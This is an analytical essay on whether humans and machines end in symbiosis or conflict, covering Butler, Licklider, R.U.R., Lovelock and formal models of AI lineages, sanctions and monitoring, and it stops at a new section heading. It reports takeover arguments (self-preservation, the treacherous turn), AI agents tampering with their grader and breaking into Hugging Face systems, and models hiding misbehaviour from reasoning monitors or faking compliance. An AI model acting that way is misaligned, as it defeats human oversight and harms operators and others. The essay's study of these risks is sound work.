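# Human–machine symbiosis or conflict as a long-run outcome

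## What do symbiosis and conflict mean here, and where do the two stories come from?

Human–machine symbiosis is a possible long-run outcome in which people and capable machines live in close, lasting association and come to rely on each other. Writers usually contrast it with conflict, in which people and machines fight until one side rules or disappears. In less dramatic outcomes between the two, machines might always remain tools, or people might live comfortably but no longer make any important decisions. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question pressing, but both stories are much older than the electronic computer. In the 1860s, one man published versions of both within about two years.

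### Butler's two letters

The English novelist Samuel Butler (1835–1902) spent five years of his twenties in New Zealand, where he read Darwin's *Origin of Species* soon after it came out. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin among the Machines", signed Cellarius. In the letter, which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler observes that machines have advanced from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants have barely changed. In his account, people keep the designs that serve them, so usefulness to people acts on machines as natural selection acts on animals. People also keep adding powers of self-regulation, which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect did for humans. If the trend continues, he argues, people will become "the inferior race", with the same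 relation to machines that horses and dogs now have to people.

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to build them, feed them, mend them and make their remains into new machines. He compares this to people's dependence on animals. If every animal in Great Britain except man died while the country was cut off from the outside world, a great many people would die too. He thinks machines would fare as badly or worse if mankind vanished.

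Butler himself undercuts this argument. He says that machines will always need people in order to reproduce, but a few lines later he allows that they may one day acquire "reproductive organs" of their own, since people have every interest in supplying them, and he notes that machines already help to make machines. Once machines could reproduce by themselves, they would no longer need people. His comparison with livestock has another weakness, which he passes over with a joke. People feed and shelter sheep because they depend on them, and then eat them. Machines cannot eat people, as Butler says, but the example still shows that dependence gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker kind in existence, and less reason to care what happens to any one member of it.

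The letter closes by urging that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that no machine be spared. Anyone who objects that this is impossible, Butler writes, only proves that human servitude has begun. It is hard to judge how far he meant this, because in the same letter he treats the knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ and muses on courtship between steam engines. Even so, serious writers still follow his reasoning that machines improve faster than people, that dependence restrains the machines for a while, and that people should act early because this restraint may lapse.

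Back in England, Butler sent the *Press* a rebuttal of his own earlier argument. In "Lucubratio Ebria", published on 29 July 1865, he says it is a mistake to think of machines as separate beings and to expect their triumph, and he attributes the mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now describes machines as "extra-corporaneous limbs". The ape that first carried a stick had lengthened its arm. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off rain, a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. A limb has no interests of its own, so it cannot be at war with its owner. But machines also change people. Butler thinks the stick helped to make the ape walk upright, and that the plough, the ship and the printing press made modern people what they are. Biologists would call this co-evolution, in which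 changes in each of two populations are partly caused by changes in the other. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of ideas about evolving machines, read the letter as an account of the good that machines might do to human evolution.

The second letter also contains a conflict, but between people. If machines are limbs, the rich have more limbs than the poor, and Butler declares that rich and poor differ more in physical organisation than any of the so-called races do. He partly withdraws the remark a few lines later, but it still matters because even a perfectly obedient machine can give one person power over another.

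Butler changed his mind again in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. People and machines evolve together through the market in the novel, and Taylor and Dorin show that the machines behave as parasites. People spend ever more labour on breeding better machines because they believe it is in their interest, while human bodies degenerate because they are no longer tested. Over nine years, Butler had described people as domestic animals, as owners of spare limbs and as hosts. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) formally test his hopeful conjecture of 1863. In their model, dependence can favour machines that help people but does not guarantee them.

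### What the biologists mean by symbiosis

Biologists disagreed for about 130 years over which of these relations to call symbiosis. Albert Bernhard Frank used the word "symbiotismus" in 1877 for the partnership of organisms in lichens, according to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*. A year later, the German mycologist Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as the living together of unlike organisms. His definition does not mention benefit, and his examples ranged from lichens to organisms that cause disease in plants and animals, as Tamarit and Andersson (2020) note in *Rethinking microbial symbioses*. Some biologists reserved the word for associations that help both sides, but textbooks now follow de Bary. In *Common themes in nutrient acquisition by plant symbiotic microbes*, a consortium that standardises the field's vocabulary calls the use of "symbiosis" for mutual benefit alone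 "common but incorrect".

*A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* defines the more specific terms by how the association affects each partner's fitness, meaning its success in surviving and reproducing.

- **Mutualism** raises the fitness of both. Rhizobia, which are bacteria that live with certain plants, supply the plant with nitrogen in a usable form and draw food from it.
- **Commensalism** raises the fitness of one and leaves the other unaffected. Some fungi that live in plant roots help the plant without gaining anything themselves.
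- **Parasitism** raises the fitness of one and lowers that of the other, as when a tapeworm feeds in its host's gut.

Dependence is separate from benefit. A partner is obligately dependent when it cannot survive or reproduce without the other, and this dependence may run one way or both. A fig tree and the insect that pollinates it depend on each other, whereas a tapeworm depends on a host that would be better off without it. So the fact that machines depend on people, or people on machines, does not show who benefits. Butler overlooks this distinction when he infers that machines will be kind because they will depend on us.

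Mutualism, commensalism and parasitism form a continuum, and a pair of organisms can move along it as their environment changes. *A Developing Symbiosis* illustrates this with a diagram of graded effects. Such shifts matter for long-run outcomes because a partnership that helps both sides today may later become a burden on one of them, even if neither sets out to exploit the other.

Applying these terms outside biology requires care because fitness is not the same as welfare. Sheep have multiplied enormously under human management, but few people would want to live as sheep do. A human–machine association could likewise increase the human population while most people found their lives worse. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to benefit. Lo and Zhao avoid this problem by counting copies, a measure that works whether or not any machine has a point of view. Families of AI systems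 replicate when companies deploy them, vary through training and compete for computing power, so one family gains on another when more copies of it are running.

### Licklider's partnership

The best-known use of "symbiosis" for people and computers comes from the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, begins with the fig tree. Only one insect pollinates the tree, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree cannot reproduce without the insect and the insect cannot eat without the tree. He then quotes a dictionary on "living together in intimate association" and adds the adjective "cooperative" in front. Most writers on people and machines have since followed him in using symbiosis to mean mutualism.

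Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. In the first, which J. D. North had earlier called "mechanically extended man", the human operator supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the arm or the eye. This is close to Butler's view of 1865, but Licklider did not count it as symbiosis, because only one kind of organism is present. In the second, a large automated system keeps human operators for the jobs that proved infeasible to automate. He did not count this as symbiosis either, and judged that no man-computer symbiosis yet existed.

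Licklider based his case for human–computer symbiosis on a small study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he counted as work. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of experimental results to a common measure, then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He readily admitted that this was a sample of one, and he hoped he was untypical. But the division of labour he proposed follows naturally from it. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that programs did not cover. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run the models against data, draw the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. They would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern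 recognition, where Licklider gave them "a clearly secondary status".

He did not expect this to be permanent. In the paper's summary, he writes without qualification that people will set the goals, but in the body he adds "at least in the early years". He calls symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and is content to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He took his dates from a study group on the Air Force's future research problems, which had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, though he adds that the "15 may be 10 or 500".

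The fig tree is therefore a poor model for the partnership that Licklider describes. The tree and its insect cannot reproduce apart. Licklider's scientist could think without a computer, only more slowly, and his computer needed a scientist because programs were still rigid. Their partnership depended on this difference in skill, which can close, and some of the researchers Licklider cites were already trying to close it. Once machines are both fast and flexible, nothing in his account gives them, or the people who pay for them, a reason to keep humans involved.

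### From *R.U.R.* to present warnings

The most famous early version of the conflict story is *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, written in 1920 and first staged in 1921. It introduced the word "robot" to English. Its Robots are artificial workers made of biochemical material, which a factory produces in enormous numbers to replace human labour. Governments have also turned them into soldiers. As human work becomes unnecessary, women stop bearing children. Then the Robots organise, issue a manifesto that calls man a parasite, and order the killing of every human being, with instructions to spare the factories and return to work afterwards.

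The people at the factory believe they have leverage, because the Robots cannot reproduce and only an old manuscript explains how to make them. The business manager proposes trading the manuscript for safe passage off the island. He also suggests shelling the factory once everyone is aboard ship. His colleagues reject the trick, but the Robots could not have known that. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot guarantee that it will keep a deal once circumstances change. There turns out to be nothing to trade, because the director's wife has burnt the manuscript, hoping to close the factory. The Robots kill everyone except one builder. A year later they beg him for the formula, because eight million of them have died and none will be left within twenty years.

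Butler's premise of 1863 holds throughout the play. The Robots depend on people to make more Robots, but they exterminate people anyway because they believe they have already learnt everything. The play therefore offers a possible case in which machines need people but do not treat them kindly, since dependence restrains only a party that knows about it and takes it into account. The play is not evidence of what real machines would do, and Čapek did not offer it as a forecast. In a reply quoted in an online introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he complained that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

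Later writers imagined machines without the Robots' weakness. Taylor and Dorin describe two examples. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines service themselves and design their own offspring. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), one side in a human war builds killer robots that repair, manufacture and redesign themselves until nobody can go near them. In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), by contrast, people and intelligent machines live together peacefully, with human creativity complementing machine logic, until invaders from another solar system wipe the people out.

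Current warnings of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, mostly no longer involve hatred either. Lo and Zhao trace one line of argument to Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may acquire incentives to preserve themselves and gather resources. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has more resources, so it might resist being switched off without hating anyone. In 2014, Nick Bostrom added the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among developers can favour self-preserving and resource-seeking systems whether or not anybody wants them.

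Some recent events strengthen these arguments. Lo and Zhao report that in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the live computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The episode shows that large numbers of machines can act together against what their operators want without declaring a revolt, though calling it a war on people would overstate it.

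### Six outcomes

Long-run outcomes are better divided into six, according to who depends on whom and who decides, than into just symbiosis and conflict.

| Outcome | Who depends on whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled tools | Machines need people to build, power and repair them; people may rely on machines heavily but can still replace them or switch them off | People, and above all the owners of the machines |
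| Mutualism | Each side gains from the other and would be worse off alone | Both, each over part of the work |
| Merger | Neither part can survive or reproduce without the other | The combined unit |
| Kept dependants | People need machines; machines do not need people | Machines |
| Gradual loss of influence | People need an economy and a state that need them less and less | People on paper; in practice, competition among organisations that run on machines |
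| Violent conflict | At least one side can do without the other, or believes that it can | Whoever wins |

The boundaries between these outcomes are less clear than they appear in the table. Controlled tools and gradual loss of influence can look identical from outside, since people hold the offices and sign the papers in both cases. They differ in whether people could change course if they wanted to. Mutualism differs from the keeping of dependants in that machines still need something only people provide. Butler's machines of 1863 were already in command but still needed people in order to reproduce, so the relationship began as mutualism. It would have become the keeping of dependants once the machines acquired reproductive organs. Merger goes further than close cooperation. Its theorists borrow the biological idea of an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which formerly separate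 units become parts of one larger unit that natural selection acts on as a whole.

Two of the six outcomes are both processes and end states. A violent conflict may end in human control, machine rule or an empty planet. Gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence, needs no attack, and it may end with people kept as dependants or no longer kept at all. People and machines also don't always form two opposing sides. Dick's killer robots came out of a war between East and West, and one group of people could still use permanently obedient machines against another.

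### Two tests of realism

To be realistic, either outcome must be reachable from present conditions by steps that somebody has both the power and a reason to take. It must also last as machines improve and the parties' numbers and incentives change.

An outcome can be easy to reach but hard to sustain. Most machines are already controlled tools, so the only doubt is whether they will stay that way. The Robots in *R.U.R.* take power quickly, but their rule can last only about twenty years. Humans kept as dependants are secure only as long as whatever keeps them continues to work. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which Taylor and Dorin count among the descendants of Butler's work, people live underground and a global Machine meets their every bodily need, until the apparatus that repairs the Machine itself falls into disrepair. Lo and Zhao similarly distinguish in their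 model between the emergence of behaviour that benefits people and its persistence. They add a further condition, that there must be enough of this behaviour for humans to survive, because it may persist at too low a level.

Neither test measures whether an outcome is good. A world of well-fed human pets might be easy to reach and very stable, but many people would still think it a disaster. An arrangement can also be worth having even if it doesn't last. Licklider thought his partnership would probably give way to machines in the end, but he expected its years to be "intellectually the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

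## Would machines that depend on people come to benefit them?

Butler's conjecture of 1863, that machines would be kind to people because they could not exist without them, still has defenders. The best known was the British scientist James Lovelock (1919–2022), who proposed the Gaia theory, in which living things and their surroundings act as one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an essay adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock (2020) expects AI systems to give rise to "cyborgs", electronic beings that design and build themselves and become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He sees no reason for war between the two. In *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, he calls overheating the greatest threat to life on Earth. He argues that cyborgs would need a cool planet as much as people do, and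 would therefore need the organic life that helps to keep it cool. He concludes that this shared dependence on Gaia will keep the peace.

But people are only a small part of organic life. Plants and algae help cool the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and they would keep doing so if people vanished. In Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, an interview from around his hundredth birthday, Lovelock said that people serve the system more through their intelligence than their metabolism. That makes their position worse, because he expects cyborgs to be far more intelligent. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, a review of the book, cyborgs would probably also cool the planet by geoengineering, which would make them less reliant even on forests.

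In Lovelock's account, people would be safe for a while, as dependants kept by the cyborgs. He says that the cyborgs will need people "initially at least", hopes for a "peaceful retirement" for flesh-and-blood humans, and supposes that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock points out that people already build server farms, chip factories and power stations for machines, mine rare earths for them, and compete with one another to do it faster. He argues that an AI that wanted more of all this could hardly improve on the arrangement, since human labour is cheap. Stock also thinks people and machines have little to fight over, because machines do best in a cold vacuum and are poorly suited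 to the Earth's wet surface.

Stock then asks how a superintelligent AI might get rid of people if it tired of them. He suggests it would wait a hundred years while people handed over their vehicles, commerce and factories and trained robots to do everything that humans do. Then it would switch itself off and leave the world in the dark. Stock does not expect this to happen. Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* reports his forecast that human and machine intelligence will merge into a planetary superorganism. Still, in his story, the service that first makes people useful to the machines later makes them dispensable, and people end up depending on machines that no longer depend on them.

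### What a need is worth

People's need for livestock did not save the animals in Butler's comparison, so Lovelock and Stock would have to show more than that machines will need people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out how much a party can gain from being needed. People and an AI divide one unit of resources. In the basic case, the AI does not care about people and gives them a share only to keep them working. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, so θ is 0 for a machine that can do nothing alone and 1 for one that needs nobody. Without a deal, the AI takes all the resources but produces only θ. With a deal, it gives people a share x and produces 1 − x. The AI gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will never give people more than 1 − θ.

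In Mohseni's model, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If a fifth is also enough to sustain human labour and institutions, a deal that leaves people no worse off remains possible until θ reaches 0.8. Growth therefore prolongs the partnership, but at θ = 1 no such deal exists, however rich the economy becomes, unless people can make a breakdown costly for the AI or the AI cares about them.

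Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with strong bargaining power needs to offer people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if talks failed. That may be less than they had before AI, for instance because machines have already outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni also shows that suppliers who can replace one another gain nothing from being needed, because they underbid each other until each gets only what it would have without a deal. Stock's servants are in that position, since countries compete to build the same power stations and chip factories. A group that controls something machines cannot get elsewhere may do very well, but everyone else then depends on that group's generosity.

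Mohseni gives two examples of partners that lost their usefulness. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, a decline that did not require hostility toward the animals. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do the mitochondrion's essential work.

### How living partnerships hold together

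Biologists have studied many other partnerships, many of which have lasted millions of years. They start from the premise that helping a partner usually takes resources an organism could use to survive and reproduce. A partner that takes without giving keeps those resources, so it should leave more offspring and spread, unless helpers gain enough in return.

Partner choice can lead a dependent organism to benefit the one it depends on. A reef fish that visits a cleaner fish to lose its parasites can go elsewhere if the cleaner bites it. Plants that have already taken bacteria into their roots cannot easily switch partners, but they can impose sanctions, as Toby Kiers and colleagues demonstrated in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003). They removed nitrogen from the air around whole soybean plants, half of a root system or single root nodules, so that the rhizobia in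 the nodules had none to convert into plant food. In all three cases the bacteria reproduced only about half as well as usual, apparently because the plants had cut the oxygen supply to the nodules that delivered nothing. These were ordinary, cooperative bacteria, so the plants were responding to the lack of nitrogen and not to the kind of bacterium.

A partnership can also last because the partners' reproduction is linked. Aphids pass certain bacteria from mother to young, so if an aphid dies without offspring, its bacteria leave no descendants either. Most AI systems have no such link with the people who use them. A company can retire a model without harming its users, and a model can keep running after all its users have died.

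Choice and sanctions work only while one partner can withhold something the other needs, as Mohseni points out. In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms used evolutionary family trees to look for cases where that need had disappeared. A mutualism can end when one partner becomes a parasite, dies out or returns to living alone. Theorists had worried mostly about parasites, but shifts to parasitism looked fairly rare in the family trees, while returns to independent life appeared in many different groups. By this analogy, people should worry more that machines will stop needing them than that machines will turn on them. Whether that is any better for people depends on what the two sides still compete for, and horses fared badly once people stopped needing them.

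People might benefit from evolving more slowly than AI. In *The Red King effect* (2003), Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann found that the slower-evolving species in a mutualism is likely to end up with the larger share of the benefits. Lo and Zhao estimate that between 25 and 120 AI generations, meaning cycles of training and deployment, fit into one human generation.

Some illustrative payoffs show how this can happen. Members of a fast species and a slow species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. When a selfish individual meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 2 and the generous one gets 1. Two generous individuals get 1.5 each, and two selfish ones get nothing. Let q be the fraction of the slow species that is selfish. A generous member of the fast species then earns 1.5 − 0.5q on average and a selfish member earns 2 − 2q, so generosity earns more whenever q is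 above one third. In that case the fast species becomes generous before the slow species has changed much. The slow species' best response is then selfishness, so it becomes selfish and stays that way. If every starting value of q is equally likely, and the difference in speed is large enough, the slow species ends up with the larger payoff two times in three.

The result depends on several assumptions. Both species must already gain from the partnership, and neither can leave it. Individuals must follow inherited types and meet more or less at random (Bergstrom and Lachmann found that structured populations increase the slow side's advantage). The payoffs must also stay fixed, and different payoffs could reverse the result. For example, if generosity were the better strategy only when q was above two thirds, the same reasoning would favour the fast species. The assumption that neither side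 can leave fits people and machines particularly badly, because machines may learn to do without people. People are also slow only as a biological species. Governments and firms can make concessions within months, so they may lack the stubbornness that makes slowness an advantage.

### Helping people as insurance

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition among developers can make selection among AI systems work against people from the start. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines a selfish trait as one that expands AIs' influence at the expense of people. By this definition, a system that helps its developers build successors that are more intelligent but less well understood is selfish, because people lose some control. If such systems perform better, competing companies will adopt them anyway, and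 people may come to rely on them irreversibly.

Lo and Zhao accept much of this. In their model, if people support all AI systems alike, behaviour that helps people never survives selection. Such behaviour may make humanity richer and better able to support AI, but rival systems that don't help get the same support without the burden of helping. To survive, helpful behaviour must give the helper a benefit that its rivals don't get, and Lo and Zhao identify protection against failure as one such benefit.

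The copies of a model share weights, data and infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once. Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at the same time on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. After a shared failure, somebody has to restore the copies. If people first restore the copies that have been useful to them, a record of helping people insures a copy against such failures.

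In the model, a lineage is a family of many AI instances that share a policy, and each instance represents a fixed amount of computing power. An instance either uses all its resources to multiply, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed action, or diverts some of them to provide a service to people, which they call aligned action. "Aligned" refers only to this behaviour, not to the instance's goals or motives.

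- f is the fraction of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action.
- p is the probability of a shared failure in any one AI generation.
- m is the number of instances that one self-directed instance leaves to the next generation in normal times.
- c is the fraction of this yield that an aligned instance gives up, so that it leaves m(1 − c).
- s is the probability that people restore an aligned instance after a failure. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they tell the two apart, from 0.5 (no better than a coin) to 1.
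- h_H is the number of instances that human restoration adds, after a failure, for each instance that receives it.
- h_A is the number that each instance leaves after a failure without human help.

In a normal generation, the lineage grows by a factor of m(1 − cf). After a failure, an aligned instance leaves an average of s·h_H + h_A descendants, and a self-directed one leaves (1 − s)h_H + h_A. The difference is r·h_H, where r = 2s − 1, so the whole lineage changes by a factor of (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H after a failure.

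Growth compounds over the generations, and one very bad generation can undo many good ones. The lineage that wins in the long run is therefore the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

A little more alignment raises the part that describes failures and lowers the part that describes normal times. At the best value of f, the gain and the loss cancel:

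p·r·h_H / [(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] = (1 − p)c / (1 − cf)

Solving for f gives the share that selection favours:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The share is 0 if the formula gives a number below 0, and 1 if it gives a number above 1. The yield m no longer appears in the formula, which is now p/c minus two terms. p/c is the value of the insurance, and it is high when failures are common and helping takes few resources. Lo and Zhao call one of the subtracted terms leakage, which arises because people sometimes restore instances that never helped them. The other is substitution, which arises because a lineage that can repair itself has less use for human repair.

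In a purely illustrative case, a failure occurs in one generation out of fifty (p = 0.02), helping people reduces growth by 5 per cent (c = 0.05), and people tell helpful instances from unhelpful ones with 90 per cent accuracy (s = 0.9, so r = 0.8). With no self-repair, the favoured share is f* = 0.4 − 0.1225, or about 0.28. A lineage with this share gives up about 1.4 per cent of its growth in normal generations, and comes out of a failure more than three times as large as a lineage that was the same size beforehand but never helps anyone. If self-repair is a fifth as effective as human repair (h_A/h_H = 0.2), the favoured share drops to about 0.03, and it is zero when the ratio exceeds about 0.23. Accuracy matters as much, because even with no self-repair, selection favours no alignment unless people's accuracy exceeds about 78 per cent.

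In this model, machines can lose their reason to help people while still depending on them a good deal. At h_A/h_H = 0.23, human repair is more than four times as effective as self-repair. Kindness ends well before dependence does, whereas Butler expected it to last as long as the machines depended on people.

### Some help may not be enough

Lo and Zhao describe human numbers with a second equation. The growth rate of the human population, per human generation, is

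γ_H + Λ[f·β₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ_H is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. Λ is exposure, or how strongly AI affects people. It rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to them.

With γ_H = 0.1, β₊ = β₋ = 1 and Λ = 1, again only as an illustration, the growth rate is 2f − 0.9, so human numbers fall unless f is at least 0.45. Combining these values with the earlier ones gives the following results.

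| Self-repair relative to human repair (h_A/h_H) | Aligned share that selection favours | Change in human numbers per human generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | −29% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | −37% |
| 0.15 | 0.09 | −51% |
| 0.23 or more | 0 | −59% |

Even perfect accuracy would not be enough here, because it would raise the aligned share only to p/c, or 0.40. Nobody would notice a problem early on, because the human population still grows with an aligned share of 0.28 while AI is scarce and exposure is below about 0.22. The same behaviour becomes fatal only when there are many more machines.

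These declines occur when people can offer only repairs. Lo and Zhao also consider rewards in normal times, such as extra computing power or money. If B is the reward as a fraction of the instance's normal yield, selection favours full alignment whenever r·B is at least c. With the values above, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough, after which every instance helps and human numbers grow. I think this qualification is important, since people already reward AI systems in normal times by paying for the ones they like. But customers reward what benefits them, while the model's result depends on rewards for what benefits people in general.

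Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of parameters, assuming no self-repair. Selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4 per cent of them without rewards, and in 36.4 per cent with a reward of B = 0.20. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes, because nobody has measured the parameters and the results depend on the ranges they chose.

### Why the help may not last

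Lo and Zhao also ask whether the conditions for alignment would last. A lineage can put resources into its own repair systems instead of into helping people. In the numerical example, if h_H is 1, each unit of yield used to help people brings in 16 units of human repair after a failure. Once a unit used for self-repair brings in more than that, selection favours self-repair alone and the aligned share drops straight to zero. A lineage can also become less dependent on people without diverting any resources. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, a growing AI population leaves less for each instance, and self-repair matters more.

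People may also fail to keep up the arrangement, because checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, while everyone enjoys the results. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited human types, one that makes the effort to target its support and one that supports machines indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful type always grows more slowly and dies out, and alignment disappears after it. If the careful type keeps enough of the benefit for itself, careful behaviour can spread, but only once enough people already practise it. I doubt that anyone inherits a tendency to audit software, and such evolution would take centuries anyway. The same free-rider problem could develop much faster among firms and governments, each of which would rather let others pay for testing. Lo and Zhao leave out the ways states deal with free riders, such as taxes and compulsory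 inspection.

Today people have a more direct method, because they decide which systems to deploy, fund and copy. Mohseni derives a simple condition for such sanctions to work. If aligned systems leave people a fifth of the resources, selfish systems spread unless they lose at least a fifth to sanctions on average. If the penalty takes half of a selfish system's resources, monitors must therefore catch at least two selfish systems in five. If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as selfish systems spread, and beyond a tipping point the selfish systems take over.

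Making the penalty harsher doesn't always help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, real compliance reduces a system's yield by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping supervision by 20 per cent, and one judgement in ten is wrong. Compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 per cent of an offender's offspring. Below that range, systems that ignore people do better. Above it, systems that fake compliance well do better, because they avoid the heavy penalties that compliant systems sometimes receive by mistake. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour while continuing it.

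Alignment imposed by people may also fade once the controls end. If people then support all systems alike and helping people reduces a system's replication by 5 per cent per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of its former value within one human generation of 50 AI cycles. If people keep targeting their support, selection works much more slowly. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of targeted support, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher during the first human generation, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach its long-run value of between 0.20 and 0.48. A society could therefore observe well-behaved machines for a century and wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

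Complete dependence does protect people from one outcome. If machines cannot repair themselves at all, then in Lo and Zhao's model the human population never shrinks away to nothing. As people become fewer they can repair less, each failure destroys more of the machines, and the harm from machines falls until people can recover. The two populations may then rise and fall in turn. Butler was right to this extent, but people who live through repeated collapses are hardly being treated kindly. The result also assumes that harm builds up gradually with the number of machines. Nothing in the equations describes a sudden attack like the one in *R.U.R.*

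With enough self-repair, the protection disappears and the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only the timing of the failures. In 52 per cent of them, alignment reached a level that secured human growth within ten human generations. In the successful run they show in detail, the machines suffered five failures in the first human generation. In the unsuccessful one they suffered only one, so the AI population grew faster and the human population began to fall before alignment had caught up.

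### Mutualism under governance

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, is more hopeful. He proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop together under institutions that keep the relationship reciprocal and reversible. His model covers physical, psychological and social layers, and includes terms for what each side supplies to the other, for conflict and for governance. He derives conditions under which the model has a single state of coexistence and returns to it after any disturbance. In his simulations, well-governed mutualism scores high on coexistence with very little domination. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, to a lasting arrangement with few benefits, or to AI systems that have no room to develop.

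Both models therefore favour a middle range of control, though for different reasons. They differ mainly in where the control comes from. Chakraborty puts governance into his equations as a stabilising term and asks what happens when it is present, while Lo and Zhao ask whether anyone would keep paying for it. A proof that governed coexistence is stable is useful because it gives institutions a goal, but it cannot show that those institutions will last if machines become more independent and gradual disempowerment sets in.

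### How much rests on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao treat each lineage's behaviour as a fixed, inherited probability. Its instances decide independently, so some help people and others do not, and this mixture provides the insurance. Actual instances may act together, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out the case in which all instances of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. Alignment then becomes all or nothing. With the illustrative values used above and no self-repair, the favoured share falls from 0.28 to zero. If people's accuracy rises from 90 to about 93 per cent, the share jumps to one. Because one technical assumption can change the result this much, the model is a poor guide to amounts, though it may still show correctly whether each factor raises or lowers alignment.

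More capable systems may also anticipate this selection. A system that expects people to restore only helpful machines can help them until it has its own means of repair, then stop without any change in its inherited type. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such strategic reasoning.

A larger objection is that people design AI systems. Developers choose what to train, test the result and discard what they dislike, which is more like dog breeding than natural selection. They can use a single training run to build in helpful behaviour that brings the system no advantage. This weakens Hendrycks's argument and Lo and Zhao's, at least while developers stay in charge. Some selection remains, however, because developers compete. A company whose careful systems lose customers to careless ones will eventually stop making careful systems. Developers also have commercial reasons to make systems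 that recover from failures by themselves, since customers hate downtime, but self-repair removes the machines' reason to help people.

The forecast of human decline depends most on the assumption that machines' self-directed activity harms people. Lo and Zhao set this harm, β₋, above zero without deriving it, and note that an economic model would have to justify the assumption. If β₋ were 0.5, half its value in the illustration, people would need an aligned share of only about 0.27, so the share of 0.28 that selection favours without self-repair would be just enough. If β₋ were 0.1 or less, people would need no help from machines.

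The question is then whether machines that pursue their own growth get in people's way. Stock thinks they would rather be in space. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if such an AI takes nothing they use, but points out that it could harm them without hostility by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. How far this happens depends on whether the machines' demand for resources has a limit and where they get those resources. For now, data centres use the same land and power grids that people use.

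## Could humans and AI merge into a single evolutionary unit?

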